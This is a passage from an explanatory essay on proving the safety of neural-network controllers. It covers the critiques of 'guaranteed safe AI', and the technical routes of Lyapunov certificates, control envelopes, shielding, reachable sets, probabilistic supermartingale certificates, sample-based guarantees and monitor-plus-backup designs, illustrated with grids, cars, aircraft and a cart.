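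One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. He also points out that self-driving cars, despite enormous investment, come with no proof that they won't crash.

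Dickson argues that predicting whether an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmful might require simulating a human body for years. That argument applies to one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, which proposes bounding the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence. A reader correctly objects that it does not apply to a narrower example of theirs, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

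The objection about complexity is weaker for power grids than for viruses, because engineers have had usable equations for grids for decades. The objection about initial conditions is also weaker, because a Lyapunov certificate covers every state in a set, so one only has to know that the grid is in that set. The other objections still apply. AI has become much better at writing proofs, but Dickson had already conceded that point, and a better proof would not have revealed the delay in the cart's measurements.

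### Conservative models, probabilities and monitors

Dalrymple and colleagues address model error mainly by making the model conservative. The model includes everything that might happen, and the proof has to hold for all of it. For the generator, one could prove convergence for every constant $p$ between 0.5 and 0.8. The certified set can then be no larger than the one for $p = 0.8$, where the limit on $V$ is a quarter of what it was. If the range includes 1.1, no certificate exists, because the claim is false. A conservative model therefore has to include the real system without including cases where the property fails.

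The dispute is mainly about whether such models exist. Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and one commenter on that post calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. The commenter may be right about human behaviour or biology, but the objection is less convincing for the load on a generator, which operators already forecast and measure.

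Where a model might still be wrong, one can bound the probability. Dickson says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may itself involve probabilities of harm, so the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

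$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

With steps of one second and $\epsilon$ of one in a million, the bound is about 92% after a day, but after a year it is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is useless. This is close to Dickson's view that we might at best get guarantees about approximations over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how long a system may run before somebody has to verify it again. Someone also has to justify $\epsilon$ with data rather than a proof.

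A third reply is to check whether the model still fits while the system runs, and the certificate can help with this. In the generator's model, $\dot{V} = -D\omega^2 - \omega\,u(\omega)$. If the load changes so that $p$ rises by 0.3, the measured $\dot{V}$ differs from the model's value by $0.3\,\omega$, so a monitor can detect the change and estimate its size. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Zikelic, 2025) describes how to monitor systems without a known model for violations of a certificate's conditions, and how to use those violations to retrain the controller and certificate.

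The proof shows that the grid settles if the model is right. Monitoring is still useful because it can reveal that the model is wrong, though the alarm must come while there is still time to act. The commenter who objected to conservative models approves of monitoring, but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which overlooks that the guarantee depends on the model.

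In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. He adds that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Another commenter doubts that this helps, because engineers' working models rely on measurements and local approximations, not derivations from fundamental physics. A third accepts that one can prove what a program does, but asks how anyone would specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in some other computer on the internet. For a grid, the design argument is the strongest of these, because increasing controllers are an example of such a design. The appeal to fundamental physics helps little, because the laws of physics don't determine future load.

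ARIA itself accepts much of the critics' case. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show people hidden assumptions and edge cases. She also lists as an open problem how an outside party can know that a proof applies to the system in question rather than another, which is Dickson's fifth point. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* Ammann counts among the most substantive critiques, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

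### Proving an envelope by hand

A guarantee is also possible without a trained certificate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method called VerSAILLE, in which a person first proves that a whole range of actions, called a control envelope, is safe. A program then verifies that the network always chooses an action within this envelope.

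Their running example is a car that approaches another car moving at constant speed. A simplified version shows the idea. Let $g$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $b$ the strongest braking available. Full braking removes the closing speed over a distance $v^2/2b$, so the car can still avoid a collision if

$$g > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Every $T$ seconds the controller picks an acceleration $a$. The envelope allows it if the same inequality will hold at the end of the interval:

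$$g - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

This assumes the car is still closing in at that point. Setting $a = -b$ turns the second inequality back into the first, so full braking is always allowed and the car never runs out of safe actions. By induction, any controller that stays inside the envelope never causes a collision. At a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s, the network may brake at any rate from about 2.35 to 5 m/s², which leaves room to save energy or make passengers comfortable.

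VerSAILLE then proceeds as follows:

1. A person proves the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for programs that interact with differential equations.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions.
3. A verifier looks for a state that satisfies the first inequality and at which the network's action violates the formula.
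4. If there is none, a theorem transfers the safety proof from the envelope to the network.

The third step involves only the network's inputs and outputs. The first step already accounts for the differential equations, so the verifier does not have to bound the dynamics and the network together.

The formulas are polynomials, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace each curve with straight-line bounds and split the question into linear ones. For their aircraft example, a naive split could produce 39 trillion questions, while theirs produces about 19,000. The straight-line bounds can cause false alarms, but within one activation region an SMT solver can check the exact polynomial with only as many variables as the network has inputs.

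They applied this to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. They proved two of the eight networks safe when the other aircraft flies level, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six are unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the pilot has just been told to climb when the advice reverses, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The two safety proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

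Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space because rare gusts could make it fail.

The aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs, are the largest they have verified. The method also needs a starting envelope, which somebody has to find for each kind of system. Their envelopes prove safety rather than stability, so a car that brakes to a halt and never moves again would pass.

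### Building the condition in, or enforcing it

Cui and colleagues build a condition for stability into their grid controllers by structuring the network so that its output increases with frequency. Someone with an existing controller that reads only its own bus could instead verify that its output increases with frequency, which is easy for a network with one input.

A third option is to enforce the condition while the system runs, which researchers call *shielding*. The car's computer checks each action the network proposes against the envelope inequality and brakes fully if the action violates it. This takes a few multiplications per decision and works for a network of any size, because it requires no proof about the network. However, performance suffers if the shield intervenes often, and the shield depends on accurate measurements of the gap and speed.

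### Reachable sets

Other tools take a set of starting states and compute a second set that is guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach from them over the next few seconds. If the second set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for that long. These tools need no Lyapunov function or envelope.

Errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, so the box grows by a factor of $0.9\sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$ per step. After ten steps it is 11 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has shrunk to about a third of its original width. Shapes that fit more closely than boxes reduce the error but rarely remove it.

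Teuber and colleagues criticise these tools for guarantees that cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, when a cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length. A finite-time guarantee can still be enough to prove stability if the computed set ends up inside a small region where a proof based on the linearised system applies, because every trajectory then converges.

### Certificates that bound a probability

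Some disturbances are random, and a guarantee against every possible sequence of them may be false. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one. It plays the role of a Lyapunov function for systems with noise. Zikelic's version proves that the system reaches a target set while avoiding an unsafe one, with probability at least $p$, if a function $V$ meets four conditions:

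- $V \ge 0$ everywhere.
- $V \le 1$ at every starting state.
- $V \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever $V \le 1/(1-p)$, the expected value of $V$ falls by at least some fixed $\epsilon > 0$ at each step.

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are never in his favour. His chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, since otherwise his expected winnings would exceed his stake. $V$ cannot keep falling by $\epsilon$ forever, so the system must eventually reach either the target or the unsafe level.

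Such a certificate can address the overloaded line. Suppose that the load on a line is $k$ steps above normal, and that each minute it falls by one step with probability 2/3 and rises by one with probability 1/3. It starts at $k = 1$, and the line overheats at $k = 10$. Take $V = 1.5^{\,k-1}$. Its expected next value is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1.5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{1.5}\right)V \approx 0.944\,V$$

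so it falls by at least 0.05 at every step until the load is back to normal. At $k = 10$, $V$ is about 38.4, so the line overheats with probability at most 1/38.4, or 2.6%. The true probability is 1 in 1,023. A base closer to 2 would bring the bound down to about 1 in 512.

For neural controllers, Zikelic trains $V$ with the same learner-verifier loop used for Lyapunov functions. The verifier checks a stricter condition on a grid of points, so its work again grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) instead builds the bounds into training and reports that this scales much better than earlier methods, but reaches practical limits at around five dimensions. The proof also depends on the assumed noise distribution. If the load rises with probability 0.6 instead of the assumed 1/3, the proof doesn't apply to the real line.

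### Guarantees from samples

*Training with Hard Constraints* also offers a version that scales much further by settling for a statistical guarantee. Its form is "probably approximately correct": with high confidence, only a small fraction of cases violate the conditions. The earlier test of a candidate on fresh random samples is a simple example. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of states violate a condition, the chance that $N$ samples all miss them is at most $e^{-\epsilon N}$. To keep this chance below $\beta$, it is enough to take

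$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\epsilon}$$

With both $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ at one in a million, this is about 14 million samples, regardless of the number of variables in the system. The violating states can still fill a large box, as in the earlier example with 20 variables.

One can also sample whole runs of the real system, which requires no equations. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without an intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That conclusion is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing the same test. They also note that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles poor evidence about later ones.

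### A simple backup controller

Dalrymple and colleagues want every safety-critical system to have a trustworthy backup, because one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car. Ammann's thesis similarly describes certifying a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller together.

The cart shows how this can work without any proof about the neural network. The backup is the saturated linear controller, for which $V = 1.5x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ falls everywhere in the set $V \le 1.84$. Let the neural controller be anything at all, limited only by the motor's maximum force of 1. Inside the set,

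$$\dot{V} = (3x_1 + x_2)\,x_2 + (x_1 + 2x_2)\,u \;\le\; 1.35\,V + 2\sqrt{V} \;\le\; 5.2$$

If the monitor checks the state every 0.1 time units, $V$ can rise by at most 0.52 between checks. So the monitor lets the network control the cart while $V$ is below 1.32 and switches to the backup otherwise. This keeps the cart in the set from which the backup can bring it to rest.

This proves that the cart stays in the set but not that it settles, because a bad network could keep it oscillating there. To guarantee convergence, the monitor must eventually switch permanently to the backup. The monitor also restricts the network to states that the backup can handle, so any ability the network has to recover from larger faults goes unused. If the model is wrong, the backup's proof may fail along with the main one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest giving the backup a less demanding specification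 and a model that assumes less about the environment.

### Search and checking in each route

The routes differ in who has to search for what, and in how much work an outsider has to do to confirm the result.

| Route | What it proves | Search | What an outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Lyapunov function | convergence from a region | for $V$, for each closed loop | a recorded proof, if there is one |
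| Envelope | safety for all time | by a person, for each kind of system | the envelope's proof, then a new run of the verifier |
| Stability by construction | convergence for a family of controllers | by a person, once per family | one proof and a condition on the weights |
| Reachable sets | safety for a fixed time | none | the bounds for every time step |
| Supermartingale | success with probability at least $p$ | for $V$, for each closed loop | a recorded proof, if there is one |
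| Samples | few violations, with high confidence | none | fresh samples |
| Monitor and backup | the state stays in the backup's set | for the backup's $V$ only | a short proof and the monitor's code |

Only reachable sets and sampling avoid the search for a certificate or envelope, but checking their results takes almost as much work as producing them. Supermartingales, like Ammann's proposal, rely on a hard search followed by an easy check, and they have the same gap because the usual verifiers don't record a proof.

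Checking is easiest when a controller is stable by construction or has a backup. For Cui and colleagues' controllers, an outsider adds up the weights and confirms that no running sum is negative. With either route, a person can do the search for a proof, because the proof concerns a simple condition or a simple controller instead of a trained network. Both routes are available only to someone who can choose the controller or add equipment around it.

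All of these routes except sampling on the real system need a model, and the factory that switches off and the measurement delay would undermine those that need one too. Sampling relies instead on the assumption that future conditions will resemble those of the test.
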